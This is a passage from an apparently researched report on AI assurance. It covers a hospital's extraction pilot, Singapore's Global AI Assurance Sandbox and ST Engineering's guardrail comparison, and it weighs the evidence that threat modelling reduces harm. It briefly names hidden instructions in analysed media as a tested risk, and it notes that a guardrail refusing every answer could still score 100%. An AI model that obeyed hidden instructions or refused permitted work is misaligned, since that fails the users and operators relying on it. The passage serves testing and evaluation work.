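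The hospital reports changing only the program's instructions, so that it would list the eight facts in a fixed format that SoftServe's scripts could read. SoftServe also suggested adding confidence scores, so that doubtful cases would go to a person, and showing a quotation from the source beside each fact. The hospital has not said publicly whether it adopted either suggestion, and the error rates are not public.

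Even a perfect result would not have justified dropping the human check. If 100 reports contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. SoftServe itself warns that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of real ones.

### The sandbox that followed

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 cases for 2026, including a chatbot for children, a hiring agent and agents for financial accounting. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance. Fourtitude also returned, with work on guardrails tailored to different jurisdictions that seems to follow on from its Malaysian tests.

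In one of the new cases, the chosen risks informed a decision about guardrails. ST Engineering's AGILTrust analyses news and other media for misinformation and predicts how audiences will react. AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* explains that the company feared alarmist or dismissive analysis, sweeping generalisations, bias, and instructions hidden in the material. The company spent about seven days defining these failures and collecting samples. The testing firm AIDX then ran the same tests with two competing guardrail products and calculated the share of cases with none of these failures.

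This method gives a company a much better basis for choosing a guardrail than a vendor's brochure does. But the measure is not enough on its own, because a product that blocked every answer might score 100%. The testers saw refusals and empty answers, and could not always tell whether the model, the application or the guardrail had caused them. Neither the scores nor the company's choice is public.

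The technology company NCS gives an account of its career-guidance chatbot that is closer to what managers need. Its *Assuring trustworthy AI* says the work produces risk registers, test results and evidence packs, without which decision-makers don't see the findings. NCS sells such services, so it has a commercial reason to promote them, but its complaint about hidden findings matches what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

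### Risks, controls and harm

The claim that threat modelling finds more relevant risks has moderate support. Half of New York's experienced staff learned something new about systems they worked on every day, and CheckMate's testers learned more from attacks designed for the service than from standard ones. Neither trial counted the relevant risks that people missed. Stevens and colleagues cite earlier experiments, mostly among students, but these compared threat-modelling methods only with one another, so they cannot show whether any method is better than none. Microsoft came closer to providing the evidence needed when it checked its 2025 predictions against a year of attacks, because it also recorded the misses.

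New York provides good evidence that threat modeling can lead to new controls. The researchers could trace each new measure to a participant's plan, and the agency's leaders monitored the work. The agency's small size probably helped, since the people who wrote the plans sat near those who could approve them. In Singapore, the tests were clearly based on the risks, but the published cases don't show which guardrails resulted from the tests.

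The only evidence that threat modelling reduces harm comes from five accounts in New York. There is none yet for AI, partly because a proper trial would have to be much larger than the Singapore pilot, which had 17 deployments. Suppose one AI deployment in ten suffers a serious incident each year, and threat modelling halves that rate. Researchers would need about 435 deployments with threat modelling and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

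A trial could be much smaller if it measured something more common, such as wrong answers that reach users. Companies could also stagger the training, which would give them a control group without denying anyone the training. For example, New York's Cyber Command could have drawn up threat models for a random half of the city government's 143 departments, agencies and offices in the first year and for the rest in the second. It could then have compared how many attacks succeeded in each half during the period before the second half began.
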